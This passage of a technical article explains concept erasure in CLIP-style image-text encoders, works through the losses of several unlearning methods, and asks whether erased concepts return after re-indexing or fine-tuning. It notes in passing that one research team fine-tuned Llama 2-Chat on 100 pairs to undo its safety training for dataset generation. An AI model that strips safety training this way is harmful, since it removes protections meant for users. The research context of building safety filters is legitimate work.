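# Concept erasure in image-text encoders, and whether erased concepts return after re-indexing or fine-tuning

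## How image-text encoders work and what it means to erase a concept

An image-text encoder uses two neural networks, one for images and one for text, to turn inputs into equal-length lists of numbers, called vectors. Training gives a picture and a matching caption similar vectors. The standard example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI published in 2021. Image search engines, content filters and image generators use such vectors. Concept erasure, also called unlearning, means changing a trained encoder so that it no longer links images and texts of a chosen concept but keeps its other abilities. The concept might be a class of object, a private person's details or pornography.

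An encoder usually stays in use long after the erasure. The owner of a photo collection may recompute its stored vectors, or a developer may train the encoder further on new data. Whether the concept then returns depends on what the erasure did to the vectors. This section uses dogs as the example of a concept to erase.

### Two encoders and one space

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, in which the image and text networks each end in a linear projection. The projection outputs a vector, called the embedding, which has the same number of entries for images and text. *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (2025) reports 512 entries for CLIP-ViT-B/32 and 768 for the larger CLIP-ViT-L/14, both widely used versions. CLIP then rescales every embedding to length one, so each photo and each caption is a point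 on the surface of a sphere.

Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, measures closeness on this sphere. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. *ICED* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which presents an erasure method for CLIP, notes that images and texts may occupy different regions of the sphere, a separation known as the "modality gap". A score between a photo and a caption is therefore not on the same scale as a score between two photos.

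### The contrastive loss

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. Radford and colleagues first tried to make the system predict the words of each caption, which learned slowly, and then settled on an easier task: given a batch of images and captions, find out which caption belongs to which image. For a batch of $N$ pairs there are $N \times N$ possible pairings, of which $N$ are right. Write sim for cosine similarity, and let $s_{ij}$ stand for the sim of image $i$ and caption $j$ divided by $\tau$. This $\tau$, the temperature, is a number that sets how sharply the loss separates near scores. Each pair $i$ then has two probabilities:

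$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ki}}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the right caption for image $i$, out of all captions in the batch, and $q_i$ is the probability that it gives to the right image for caption $i$. The loss, a two-way version of a formula known as InfoNCE, averages the negative logarithms of both:

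$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{-\ln p_i - \ln q_i}{2}$$

Take a batch of three pairs with these invented similarities:

| | "a dog on grass" | "a cat on a sofa" | "a pizza" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog photo | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| cat photo | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| pizza photo | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.32 |

With $\tau = 0.1$, the dog photo's row becomes 3.0, 2.0 and 0.5. Exponentiating gives about 20.1, 7.4 and 1.6, so the dog caption gets 20.1 out of 29.1, a probability of 0.69. The dog photo's share of the loss is the negative logarithm of 0.69, which is 0.37. The other half of the formula uses the columns to calculate how likely each of the three photos is to match a given caption. For "a dog on grass", the dog photo gets 0.65, for a loss of 0.43. The average loss over all three rows and all three columns is about 0.33.

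Training adjusts both networks to reduce this number by raising the scores on the diagonal and lowering the rest. Mismatched pairs with high scores have the most effect, so the cat caption adds far more to the dog photo's error than the pizza caption does. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each dog photo was compared with thousands of captions at once, some of them surely about other dogs.

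Photos of dogs end up near one another even though no term in the formula compares two images. They all have to lie near captions about dogs, and the image network can only put them there by learning what dogs look like. An erasure method can break the link between photo and caption without removing the network's ability to distinguish dogs in images.

### Four uses of the same vectors

The two encoders work independently, so a company can embed its whole photo collection before anyone searches it. The stored embeddings form the index, or gallery. At 512 four-byte numbers per photo, the embeddings for ten million photos take up about 20 gigabytes.

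In text-to-image search, the system embeds a query such as "dog on a beach" and returns the photos whose stored vectors are nearest to it. In image-to-image search, the user uploads a photo of a dog, and the system compares that photo's embedding with the same index without using the text encoder.

Zero-shot classification labels an image without training on labelled examples. The system embeds a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and picks the class whose text embedding is nearest to the image embedding. Radford and colleagues point out that the text encoder therefore generates a linear classifier that runs on the image embedding, with each sentence's embedding supplying the weights for its class. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of object photos, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled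 training images.

A filter can use the same comparison to block images. A website that bans dog pictures could embed each upload and block those that score too high against "a photo of a dog". Selvas-Sala, Kang and Gomez (2026) used a CLIP model to screen the synthetic portraits for *SALMUBench*, their benchmark for erasing private facts from CLIP, and discarded images it flagged for visual distortions or for showing several people. A site could also train a small classifier on image embeddings, so that the filter no longer depends on the text encoder.

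### Why people want concepts removed, and why they seldom retrain

Privacy is the oldest motive for erasing a concept. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and researchers often take this right to cover models trained on the data too. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, caution that this reading is still debated. Selvas-Sala and colleagues show that a CLIP model can link a face to a phone number from its training data. Other common motives are to remove sexual or violent material and copyrighted characters. Few people want to erase dogs, but dogs are a good test case because public datasets contain many of them and they resemble concepts that should be kept, such as cats and horses.

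The most direct method is to delete the dog pictures from the training data and train again, but this takes a lot of computing. Radford and colleagues needed 12 days on 256 graphics processors for their largest vision transformer, and 18 days on 592 for their largest ResNet. Newer hardware is faster, but Selvas-Sala and colleagues still report about 65 hours on 128 Nvidia H100 processors for their CLIP models. An organisation that gets deletion requests every week cannot retrain for each one, though it could collect them and retrain occasionally. Outsiders who downloaded OpenAI's CLIP cannot use this method at all, because OpenAI's 400 million training pairs are private.

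Even with an unlimited budget, erasing dogs from a model would require someone to find all the dog pictures in its training data. Pujol Vidal, Nasrollahi and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Machine Unlearning in Hyperbolic vs. Euclidean Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, when they erased dogs from a CLIP model trained on captioned pictures from Reddit. Their forget set, meaning the examples of the concept to remove, consisted of 511,585 image-caption pairs from 22 forums with names like "corgi" and "rarepuppers". Everything else was the retain set, on which the model's behaviour should not change. But the retain set included a forum called "alltheanimals", which may well contain dogs, so the model may have been trained to forget some dog pictures and retain others.

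*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two goals. "Untraining" cancels the effect of the particular examples in the forget set. A model retrained without those 511,585 pairs would still recognise a corgi if enough corgis remained elsewhere in its data, and this would count as successful untraining. "Unlearning" aims for a model equivalent to one that never trained on any instance of the concept, and treats the forget set as only a sample of those instances. Concept erasure is unlearning in this sense, which is the harder task. It is harder still because one picture holds several concepts. Lin and colleagues object that removing a whole image of a dog also removes the sofa the dog was lying on.

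### A definition by inequalities

Pujol Vidal and colleagues give a formal definition of concept removal. Let $f_{\text{img}}$ and $f_{\text{txt}}$ be the original encoders and $f^*_{\text{img}}$ and $f^*_{\text{txt}}$ the changed ones. For a dog photo and its caption, $(x_f, t_f)$, there must be a pair $(x, t)$ in the retain set such that

$$\text{sim}(f^*_{\text{img}}(x_f), f^*_{\text{txt}}(t_f)) \ll \text{sim}(f^*_{\text{img}}(x_f), f^*_{\text{txt}}(t))$$

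$$\text{sim}(f^*_{\text{img}}(x_f), f^*_{\text{txt}}(t_f)) \ll \text{sim}(f^*_{\text{img}}(x), f^*_{\text{txt}}(t_f))$$

and for all pairs in the retain set

$$\text{sim}(f^*_{\text{img}}(x), f^*_{\text{txt}}(t)) \approx \text{sim}(f_{\text{img}}(x), f_{\text{txt}}(t)).$$

In the batch of three, the dog photo should now score much higher with another caption, such as "a cat on a sofa", than with its own. The caption "a dog on grass" should score much higher with the cat photo than with the dog photo. The cat and pizza pairs should score the same as before.

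Pujol Vidal and colleagues add that concept removal is a recent problem with no established formal definition. Their own definition doesn't specify how large a difference $\ll$ requires. Read literally, it also requires only one competing pair, and for a badly captioned photo there may already be one among millions of retained pairs, even with an unaltered encoder. In practice they measure zero-shot accuracy instead, such as how often the changed model still labels dog photos as dogs.

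The larger gap is that every inequality compares an image with a text. An engineer could satisfy all of them by moving the embeddings of dog captions and leaving the image encoder unchanged. Any two dog photos would then be as close together as before.

### Three things "erased" can mean

A photo-sharing company that says it has erased dogs from its search engine may mean only that dogs no longer appear in the results. It could do this by blocking the word "dog" in the search box, without changing the encoder, but a user who typed "labrador" would get around the block. Bogen and colleagues call such measures suppression and expect them always to be imperfect.

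The company may instead have broken the association between images and text, as the definition of Pujol Vidal and colleagues requires. Then the embedding of a dog photo no longer lies near that of the word "dog", or of "labrador" if the method generalised well, and text search fails because the encoder itself has changed. But a user who uploads a picture of a dog might still find every dog in the collection.

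Or the information may be gone from the image embedding. In that case nobody could tell from the stored vectors which photos show dogs, whether by comparing them with text or other photos or by training a new classifier on them. This is the strongest of the three claims, and zero-shot accuracy cannot establish it. Pujol Vidal and colleagues found that dog photos remained easy to separate after the erasure.

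Researchers on language models rank degrees of forgetting in much the same way. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, ranks them from "behavioral suppression" through weakened internal representations to true forgetting, and places many existing methods near the bottom. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) explains mathematically why a model can suppress a concept without forgetting it. Changes to the decoder, the part that turns internal states into words, can remove almost all of a concept from the output, but how much remains in the internal states depends only on the rest of the network. CLIP has no decoder, but in zero-shot classification the text embeddings do a similar job, since they are the weights applied to the image embedding.

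The parallel has a limit. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows for small networks that if training leaves the encoder fixed, the encoder's representation necessarily survives, so finding it intact is not a discovery. Some CLIP methods do change the image encoder (Lin and colleagues train it directly), and for those methods we can only learn how much of the dog concept remains by measuring it.

### Re-indexing, fine-tuning and the two yardsticks

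Re-indexing, or backfilling, means recomputing the stored embeddings with a changed encoder. Until then, the index holds vectors from the old encoder, while query vectors come from the new one.

Fine-tuning means training the encoder, or small parts added to it, on new data after the erasure. The purpose may be unrelated to the erased concept. *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?*, for instance, fine-tunes CLIP on artificial diagrams.

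A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on frozen embeddings to test whether they still encode a concept in a form it can read. Radford and colleagues preferred probes to fine-tuning for judging CLIP's embeddings because fine-tuning changes the embeddings and can hide what they originally lacked. A failed probe does not prove that the information is absent, since a more flexible classifier might still find it.

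A clean reference model is trained from scratch without the concept's data, so it shows what true removal would look like. A model trained without dogs will still have learned fur, muzzles and four legs from cats and horses, and a probe could probably use those features to pick out dogs fairly well. A concept should therefore count as "gone from the embedding" if it is no more readable there than in the clean model. Clean models are rare because they are expensive to train, though Selvas-Sala and colleagues trained one for their benchmark of private facts.

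The clean model matters just as much for fine-tuning. Any encoder will learn to recognize dogs if trained on enough dog pictures, so the concept's return after such training is weak evidence that erasure failed. For judging erasure, relearning means regaining the concept faster or more fully than a clean reference model would learn it from the same data. Selvas-Sala and colleagues propose a standard test of how quickly an erased CLIP model relearns, but leave it to future work.

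We therefore need evidence on two questions. When the company recomputes its index with the erased encoder, do dogs return to the search results, and for which kinds of query? If somebody trains that encoder further, does it learn the concept of dogs sooner or more fully than an encoder that never had it?

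## Erasing a concept by training the encoder further

One family of methods erases a concept by training the finished encoder further with a new loss. These methods need a forget set and nearly always a retain set. To erase "dog", for example, some methods push the embeddings of dog photos and dog captions apart, some move both towards a harmless substitute, and a recent one tries to subtract the dog from the photo's embedding and keep the rest.

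Training an encoder further on data that leaves out a concept does little to erase it. When Pujol Vidal and colleagues trained their CLIP model further on pictures without dogs, it still recognised 63.6% of the dogs in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes, down from 66.4% before. To erase the concept, the loss has to act on it directly.

### Breaking the link between photo and caption

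The simplest method, gradient ascent, changes the weights to raise the contrastive loss on the forget set alone, so the model gets worse at matching dog photos with their captions. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment Calibration*, adopted it from work on image classifiers. They could not use methods that give the forget set wrong labels, because contrastive training has no labels.

The dog photo from the earlier batch of three has a similarity of 0.30 with its caption, "a dog on grass". Gradient ascent uses only forget pairs, so a second dog pair replaces the cat and pizza pairs. Its caption, "a puppy in a basket", has a similarity of 0.24 with the first photo. At $\tau = 0.1$, the model gives "a dog on grass" a probability of 0.65. The derivative of $-\ln p_i$ is −0.35 with respect to the right caption's score and +0.35 with respect to the puppy caption's score. Gradient ascent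 therefore lowers the first score and raises the second, both with strength 0.35. If a push of strength 1 moves a similarity by 0.1, the photo's similarity falls from 0.30 to 0.265 with its own caption and rises from 0.24 to 0.275 with the puppy caption.

When every photo and caption in a batch is about a dog, gradient ascent makes each photo fit the wrong captions better, but those captions are also about dogs. The loss on such a batch measures how well the model tells one dog from another, so raising it makes the model confuse dogs with each other. It doesn't directly weaken the link between dog photos in general and the word "dog". That link may still break, because real updates change weights that all pictures share, but then other links can break too.

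The method is also hard to control. The push on a matched pair has strength $1 - p_i$, so it is close to zero while the model assigns a high probability to the right caption, and it grows as the erasure succeeds. The loss has no built-in stopping point. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the method had almost no effect. The average similarity of the forgotten pairs stayed at 0.62, compared with 0.50 for a CLIP model retrained without them. In *CLIPErase*, by Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), it reduced accuracy on the classes they meant to keep from 73% to 5%. The usual fix is to add the ordinary contrastive loss on the retain set, a combination that Wang and colleagues call NegGrad.

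Alignment Calibration, the method that Wang and colleagues propose themselves, changes the loss more selectively. The photo's half of the contrastive loss splits into two parts:

$$-\ln p_i = -s_{ii} + \ln \sum_k e^{s_{ik}}$$

The term $-s_{ii}$ attracts the photo to its own caption. The logarithm repels it from every caption in the batch, most strongly from those with high scores. Gradient ascent reverses both parts. Alignment Calibration reverses only the attraction, keeps the repulsion, and adds a term for mismatched pairs:

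$$L_{\text{forget}} = -\alpha\,\underset{i \neq j}{\text{mean}}\; s_{ij} \;+\; \beta\,\underset{i}{\text{mean}}\; s_{ii} \;+\; \gamma\,\underset{i}{\text{mean}}\,\ln\Big(\underset{k}{\text{mean}}\; e^{s_{ik}}\Big)$$

The indices $i$ and $j$ range over the forget pairs in the batch, and $k$ ranges over all captions in the batch, including the retained ones. Wang and colleagues call the part with $\alpha$ "negative alignment calibration", the part with $\beta$ "positive alignment calibration" and the part with $\gamma$ "performance preserving". The full loss is the ordinary contrastive loss on the retain set plus $L_{\text{forget}}$, scaled by the size of the forget set relative to the retain set.

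The two dog pairs are now in one batch with the cat and the pizza, and all three weights are 1. The table shows the first dog photo's similarity with each caption after one push, for each term alone and for all terms together. It omits the scaling factor.

| Caption | Before | Positive term ($\beta$) | Performance-preserving term ($\gamma$) | Negative term ($\alpha$) | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
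| "a dog on grass" | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| "a puppy in a basket" | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| "a cat on a sofa" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| "a pizza" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The positive term lowers the matched pair's score by the full 0.1. The performance-preserving term divides a single reduction among the four captions in proportion to their probabilities (0.50, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.04), so the score for "a dog on grass" falls the most here too. The negative term raises the puppy caption's score by 0.1. The retain loss pushes the cat photo away from the dog captions, as ordinary training would.

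Wang and colleagues added the negative term, even though it raises the similarity of some dog captions during an erasure of dogs, so that people who request a deletion can see that it happened. These people can only compare the similarities of their own pictures before and after. In a test on an image-only encoder, full retraining without 4,500 photos lowered the similarity between two altered copies of the same photo by only 0.025 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.081. Someone with a handful of photos might therefore see no drop and wrongly conclude that the company had done nothing. Raising the similarity of mismatched pairs gives them a visible change, but it also makes the model look less like a retrained one. In a sample of six pairs from COCO, a set of captioned photos, Alignment Calibration raised the mismatched similarities by 0.14 to 0.48, whereas retraining moved them in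 both directions and mostly by less than 0.2.

Wang and colleagues tested CLIP on a random tenth of COCO, where a mismatched caption could be about anything. When Pujol Vidal and colleagues used the method on dogs, every mismatched caption in the forget set was another dog caption. If all similarities between dog photos and dog captions rise by the same small amount, $L_{\text{forget}}$ changes in proportion to $\beta + \gamma P - \alpha$, where $P$ is the share of probability the model gives to dog captions. Training lowers these similarities as a group only if that sum is positive, so when the forget set is a whole concept, the negative term works against the erasure and the other two have to outweigh it. With $\alpha = \gamma$ and $\beta = 0$, the sum is never positive. Pujol Vidal and colleagues tried that setting, and their model still recognised 45.6% of the CIFAR-10 dogs, hardly fewer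 than the 48.1% after further training on all the data, dogs included. With $\beta$ at 0.5 and the other weights at 0.75, the figure fell to 21.2%.

CLIPErase has no such term. Its loss consists of three modules, which Yang and colleagues weight 3, 1 and 3:

- The forgetting module is the average similarity of the matched forget pairs, which training lowers.
- The retention module is the ordinary contrastive loss on the retain set.
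- The consistency module turns each retained embedding into a probability distribution with a softmax and penalises its divergence from the distribution that the original encoder gives. It does this for images and for texts separately.

Only the forgetting module acts on the dog pair when its similarity is 0.30. It pushes the pair down with the same strength whether the similarity is 0.30, 0 or −0.5. Yang and colleagues expect it to drive matched pairs to zero or below, which can be too low. The pizza photo scores 0.06 with "a dog on grass", and a model without the concept of a dog might give a dog photo about the same score. If the dog photos ended at −0.3, they would score lower than the pizza photos, and anyone could find them by sorting the collection from lowest score to highest. The positive term of Alignment Calibration has the same risk.

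The two protective modules are weaker than their names suggest. If an embedding's 512 entries go into the softmax unscaled, rotating the embedding until its cosine similarity with the original is 0.9 adds only about 0.0002 to the consistency loss. The retention module also trains the encoder on the classes it is meant to protect, which raised accuracy on them from 73% to 91% in the CIFAR-100 test. Because the training data for OpenAI's CLIP is private, anyone erasing a concept from it has to use substitute data of this kind, and the retention loss protects only the abilities that the substitute data covers.

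Alignment Calibration and CLIPErase each change both encoders and need captioned pictures for the forget set and the retain set. Yang and colleagues argue against changing only one encoder. When they applied gradient ascent to the text encoder alone and used it in the image generator Stable Diffusion, the pictures were distorted or still showed the concept. They also want to remove single associations, such as the one between the word "apple" and the fruit, without losing the link to Apple's phones. Neither method directly changes the similarity between two dog photos, because every forgetting term compares a photo with a caption.

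### Moving the concept somewhere safe

Training an encoder to push a photo away from its caption does not specify where the photo's embedding should end up. In *Safe-CLIP*, Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) specify this by training CLIP to treat a violent or sexual picture as if it were a harmless picture of the same scene, and to treat text the same way. This requires data in which every unsafe item has a safe partner.

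No such collection existed, so Poppi and colleagues built one, called ViSU. It contains 165,000 sets, each with a safe photo, its caption, an unsafe caption and an unsafe image. The safe photos and captions come from COCO. To write the unsafe captions, they trained the language model Llama 2-Chat on 100 hand-checked pairs of safe and unsafe sentences, which was enough to undo its safety training. They then trained it to prefer rewrites that GPT-3.5 rated unsafe and that stayed close to the original caption in CLIP's text space. An image generator produced the unsafe images from these captions, which cover twenty categories, including nudity, blood, theft and vandalism. GPT-3.5 classified 79.1% of the unsafe captions as unsafe, so about a fifth of the "unsafe" examples may be harmless.

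Write $V$ and $T$ for the image and text encoders in training, $V_0$ and $T_0$ for frozen copies of the originals, $v$ and $t$ for the safe photo and caption, and $v^*$ and $t^*$ for the unsafe ones. Training aims at

$$V(v^*) \approx V_0(v), \qquad T(t^*) \approx T_0(t)$$

while $V(v)$ and $T(t)$ stay where they were. Two redirection losses pursue the first aim. One is a contrastive loss that matches each unsafe image with the frozen embedding of the safe caption, and each unsafe caption with that of the safe photo. The other raises the cosine between the unsafe image and the safe photo, and between the unsafe caption and the safe caption. Two preservation losses hold the safe items in place, one by comparing each with its own frozen embedding and one by repeating CLIP's contrastive training on safe pairs. Both encoders change, but through LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original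 weights alone and trains small added matrices.

Suppose the dog pair's safe partner is a photo with the caption "a cat on grass", and the original encoders give this cat pair a similarity of 0.28. The redirection losses pull both the dog photo and the dog caption towards the old embeddings of the cat photo and the cat caption, while the preservation losses hold the cat pair still. No term acts on the similarity of 0.30 between the dog photo and its own caption. If $V(v^*)$ and $T(t^*)$ reached their targets exactly, the dog photo would have the cat photo's embedding and the dog caption would have the cat caption's, so their similarity would be 0.28. A search for dogs would still match dog photos almost as well as before, but it would match cat photos equally well. Even a perfect result would therefore fail the definition by inequalities, which requires the dog photo to score far lower with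 its own caption than with some other caption.

Safe-CLIP's loss compares images with images, which Alignment Calibration and CLIPErase do not do for CLIP. If training moved a dog photo's embedding onto that of its paired cat photo, no classifier could tell the two apart from their embeddings, and image-to-image search would confuse them too. But the loss does not directly affect unsafe images that differ from those in ViSU, which are all synthetic.

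*SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi et al., 2025) argues that Safe-CLIP damages the embedding space because it fixes one target for each unsafe item. In one example from ViSU, a caption about a deadly-looking gun on a table next to a child is paired with a safe caption about a bundt cake on a table next to fruit. Training the encoder to match the two moves its representation of guns beside children towards that of cake, which distorts both. "A kid sitting at a table with some food" would be a much closer match for the unsafe caption.

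They think the contrastive form of the loss makes this worse. It treats every other safe caption in the batch as a wrong answer and pushes the gun picture away from it. If the caption about the kid at the table is in the same batch, the loss pushes the gun picture away from its best alternative.

In the SafeR-CLIP paper's comparison, Safe-CLIP lowered average zero-shot accuracy over 11 datasets from 74.3% to 52.2%. The choice of targets explains only part of this drop, because a CLIP model trained on just the safe half of ViSU, with no redirection, also fell to 67.3%. SafeR-CLIP reached 60.2%, recovering about half of the additional loss from redirection.

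SafeR-CLIP makes three changes. Before training starts, the frozen text encoder compares each unsafe caption with every safe caption in the dataset and picks the nearest, and the photo that belongs to this caption becomes the image target. Call the new safe pair $(\hat v, \hat t)$. Captions alone decide the match, so the chosen photo may resemble the unsafe image less than its caption suggests. Next, the cross-modal contrastive loss gives way to a comparison between two captions:

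$$\ln\left(1 + e^{\,\text{sim}(V(v^*),\, T_0(t^*)) \,-\, \text{sim}(V(v^*),\, T_0(\hat t))}\right)$$

The same formula, with images and texts swapped, trains the text encoder. Training starts with unsafe captions that are already close to their safe targets, adds harder ones in the second epoch, and includes the hardest from the third epoch on.

This loss does act on the dog photo's similarity of 0.30 with the old dog caption. If the nearest safe caption is "a cat on a sofa", at 0.20, the exponent is 0.10, the loss is 0.74 and its derivative is 0.52. Training therefore lowers the photo's similarity with the dog caption and raises its similarity with the cat caption, both with strength 0.52. After the two similarities have swapped values, to 0.20 and 0.30, the strength is still 0.48. Because the formula has no temperature, the strength hardly falls once the photo is closer to the safe caption,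 and only the other losses stop the similarities from changing further.

SafeR-CLIP keeps the preservation losses and the loss that pulls each unsafe image towards a safe photo, but uses the nearer target. Like Safe-CLIP, it needs the same paired data and changes both encoders through LoRA. It also shares Safe-CLIP's weakness. The new term pushes the dog photo away from the dog caption's original position, but the caption moves too, and both move towards a safe photo and caption that match each other.

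### Hyperbolic space

Pujol Vidal and colleagues adapted Alignment Calibration to MERU, a relative of CLIP that places images and texts in hyperbolic space. Room in this space grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of branches in a tree grows with height, so it suits hierarchies. In MERU, a general text such as "dog" should lie nearer the centre than a particular dog photo, and the photo should lie inside a cone that opens outward from the text. The adapted method keeps the $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ terms but replaces cosine similarity with negative hyperbolic distance. It adds one loss that keeps retained photos inside their captions' cones and another that pushes dog photos towards the edge of their captions' cones. This push stops at the edge, unlike CLIPErase's constant push. An optional term draws the forget set's embeddings towards the centre, where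 they take part less in the hierarchy. The method changes both encoders and uses the same captioned pictures as for CLIP.

Pujol Vidal and colleagues found that the text embeddings for dogs moved towards those for cats and towards the centre, while the image embeddings still grouped by class. With hyperbolic training, recognition of CIFAR-10 dogs fell to zero, compared with 21.2% for the ordinary version on CLIP, but retained accuracy was also lower, at 54.0% compared with 58.7%. The comparison used only one random seed, and the hyperbolic training needed limits on gradient size to stay stable. It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the geometry, since moving a text embedding is enough to ruin zero-shot classification in either space.

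### Taking the dog out of the photo

ICED splits the embedding of a dog photo into named parts and tries to remove only the dog, whereas the methods so far treat the photo as a single item. Lin and colleagues first use a multimodal language model (ChatGPT) to list the objects, attributes and settings in the forget set. They then remove duplicates and rare entries and add common backgrounds and synonyms. A vocabulary of 500 concepts was enough in their tests on CIFAR-10.

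CLIP's text encoder turns every concept in the list into a vector. To reduce the modality gap, Lin and colleagues subtract the average image embedding from each image and the average concept embedding from each concept, and rescale the results to length one. They then look for a short recipe that rebuilds the photo from the concepts. Let $z$ be the centred photo, $C$ the matrix of centred concepts and $w$ the list of amounts. The recipe minimises

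$$\lVert Cw - z \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1, \qquad w \geq 0$$

Minimizing the squared distance makes the recipe accurate, and penalizing the sum of the amounts sets most of them to zero. A photo's recipe might be 0.6 "dog", 0.3 "grass" and 0.1 "fence". Lin and colleagues compute these recipes once, before changing the encoder.

Training then uses three losses. The global preservation loss is CLIP's contrastive loss on the retain set. For the intra-instance preservation loss, the method rebuilds the photo's embedding without "dog" and its synonyms, adds back the average image embedding, and pulls the encoder's output towards the result. The forgetting loss lowers the cosine similarity between the rebuilt dog part and the embedding minus that part.

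The intra-instance loss lets the similarity between the dog photo and its caption settle at a natural level. Suppose that of their 0.30 similarity, 0.15 comes from the average that all photos share, 0.10 from "dog" and 0.05 from "grass". Removing the dog part leaves about 0.20, which is what this photo scores with "a cat on a sofa". The photo still matches the grass in its caption, and nothing pushes the similarity below zero.

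The forgetting loss pushes the photo's embedding away from the rebuilt dog part. If both have length one and $c$ is the cosine between them, the quantity in the loss is $-\sqrt{(1-c)/2}$, which keeps falling until $c = -1$. Lin and colleagues describe the loss as decorrelating the dog from the rest of the picture, but that would mean bringing a cosine to zero. In their CIFAR-10 test on the class "airplane", this loss alone took recognition of airplanes to zero but also cut accuracy on the other classes from 67% to 41%. The preservation losses have to counteract it, and Lin and colleagues give the intra-instance loss a weight of 95, against 0.5 for the forgetting loss.

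They also prove a theorem about selectivity. Subtracting the dog part lowers a photo's score for "dog" by at least an amount proportional to the dog's share of the recipe. The remaining score has an upper bound that depends on how much the other concepts overlap with "dog" and on the recipe's error. The theorem applies to the vector after the subtraction, and does not show that the trained encoder will output this vector for photos in the forget set or for new photos of dogs.

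ICED changes only the image encoder. It needs pictures of the concept, a language model to describe them, and captioned or labelled pictures for the retain set. The embedding of the word "dog" stays the same, so erasure depends on how well the image encoder learns to leave dogs out. The vocabulary also limits erasure. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may miss concepts, that words capture abstract or relational knowledge poorly, and that the method cannot guarantee the removal of every trace. If part of what makes a dog recognisable is missing from the vocabulary, or the method assigns it to "fur" or "animal", the intra-instance loss can preserve it along with the grass.

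## Erasing a concept by editing selected weights or projecting it out

The methods described so far train the encoder over many batches, and most need extra losses to protect the concepts that should stay. Other methods limit the damage to those concepts by changing less of the network. Some find the weights or layers that matter most for dogs and change only those. Others edit only the last linear layer of one encoder, and a recent one calculates that edit from a formula without training.

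### Shrinking the weights that matter for dogs

A weight matters for dogs if a small change to it makes the model noticeably better or worse at recognising them. The weight's Fisher information for dogs measures this by averaging, over all the dog photos, the squared derivative of the loss with respect to the weight. Squaring keeps positive and negative derivatives from cancelling.

Selective Synaptic Dampening compares each weight's Fisher information for the concept being erased with its Fisher information for everything else. Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025), in *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, adapted the method to CLIP so they could measure how well the model learns new classes from a few examples. CLIP has almost certainly seen the classes in the usual test datasets, so they first had to erase whole datasets of classes. Methods that work from class names alone destroyed too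 much other knowledge at that scale.

Their loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that CLIP gives to the right class name in zero-shot classification. Let $F_{f,i}$ and $F_{r,i}$ be the Fisher information of weight $\theta_i$ on the forget set and the retain set. Each weight then changes as follows:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} \beta_i\,\theta_i & \text{if } F_{f,i} > \alpha F_{r,i} \\ \theta_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \beta_i = \min\left(\lambda\,\frac{F_{r,i}}{F_{f,i}},\; 1\right)$$

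The number $\alpha$ sets how selective the method is, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly it shrinks the weights it selects. Here are two invented weights, with $\alpha = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$:

| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Value before | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Fisher information, dogs | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Fisher information, retain set | 0.0005 | 0.010 |
| Ratio of the two | 40 | 2 |
| Dampening factor $\beta$ | 0.025 | none |
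| Value after | 0.02 | 0.50 |

Weights A and B matter equally for the dog class. The method reduces A almost to zero but leaves B alone because other classes also depend on it.

Dampening starts abruptly at the threshold, because any weight the rule selects has a ratio above $\alpha$ and therefore a dampening factor below $\lambda/\alpha$. With these settings, a weight with a ratio of 10.1 loses about 90% of its value, while a weight with a ratio of 9.9 loses nothing. Weights that the encoder uses for dogs and also for cats and horses therefore survive, which could help it regain the concept in later training. Fisher information is also a local measure that describes the effect of a tiny change to a weight, but the method makes a very large one.

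The loss depends on both encoders, so the method can select weights in either. It needs labelled photos of the classes to forget and of other classes to keep. Kravets and colleagues found that a few retained datasets were enough to keep CLIP's accuracy almost unchanged on datasets they had held out.

### Forgetting some airplanes and keeping others

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models*, use a similar comparison to select whole layers. They want to erase part of a class, such as Boeing airplanes, and keep airplanes by other manufacturers. They assume that both groups may be labeled only "airplane". The image encoder therefore has to treat Boeings differently from other airplanes, because changing the text encoder's embedding of "airplane" would change its similarity to every airplane photo.

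For each layer of the image encoder, Zhang and colleagues compute the gradient of the similarity between photo and label. They divide the gradient's average square on the forget set (the Boeing photos) by its average square on a retain set of similar subgroups (the other airplanes). They add low-rank (LoRA) updates to the layers with the highest ratios and freeze the rest. They then train these updates to lower the similarity between the Boeing photos and the word "airplane".

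This also damages the recognition of other airplanes and even of unrelated classes, so two repair stages follow. The "reminding" stage trains the encoder on the retain set. Because these photos may differ from CLIP's private training data, Zhang and colleagues first alter them slightly, until their features match the average and variance that the encoder's batch normalisation layers stored during its original training. Among CLIP's image encoders, only the ResNets have these layers, not the vision transformers. To limit the drift, the method also keeps a running average of the weights that starts from the original encoder.

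The "restoring" stage mixes the weights of the new encoder with those of the original:

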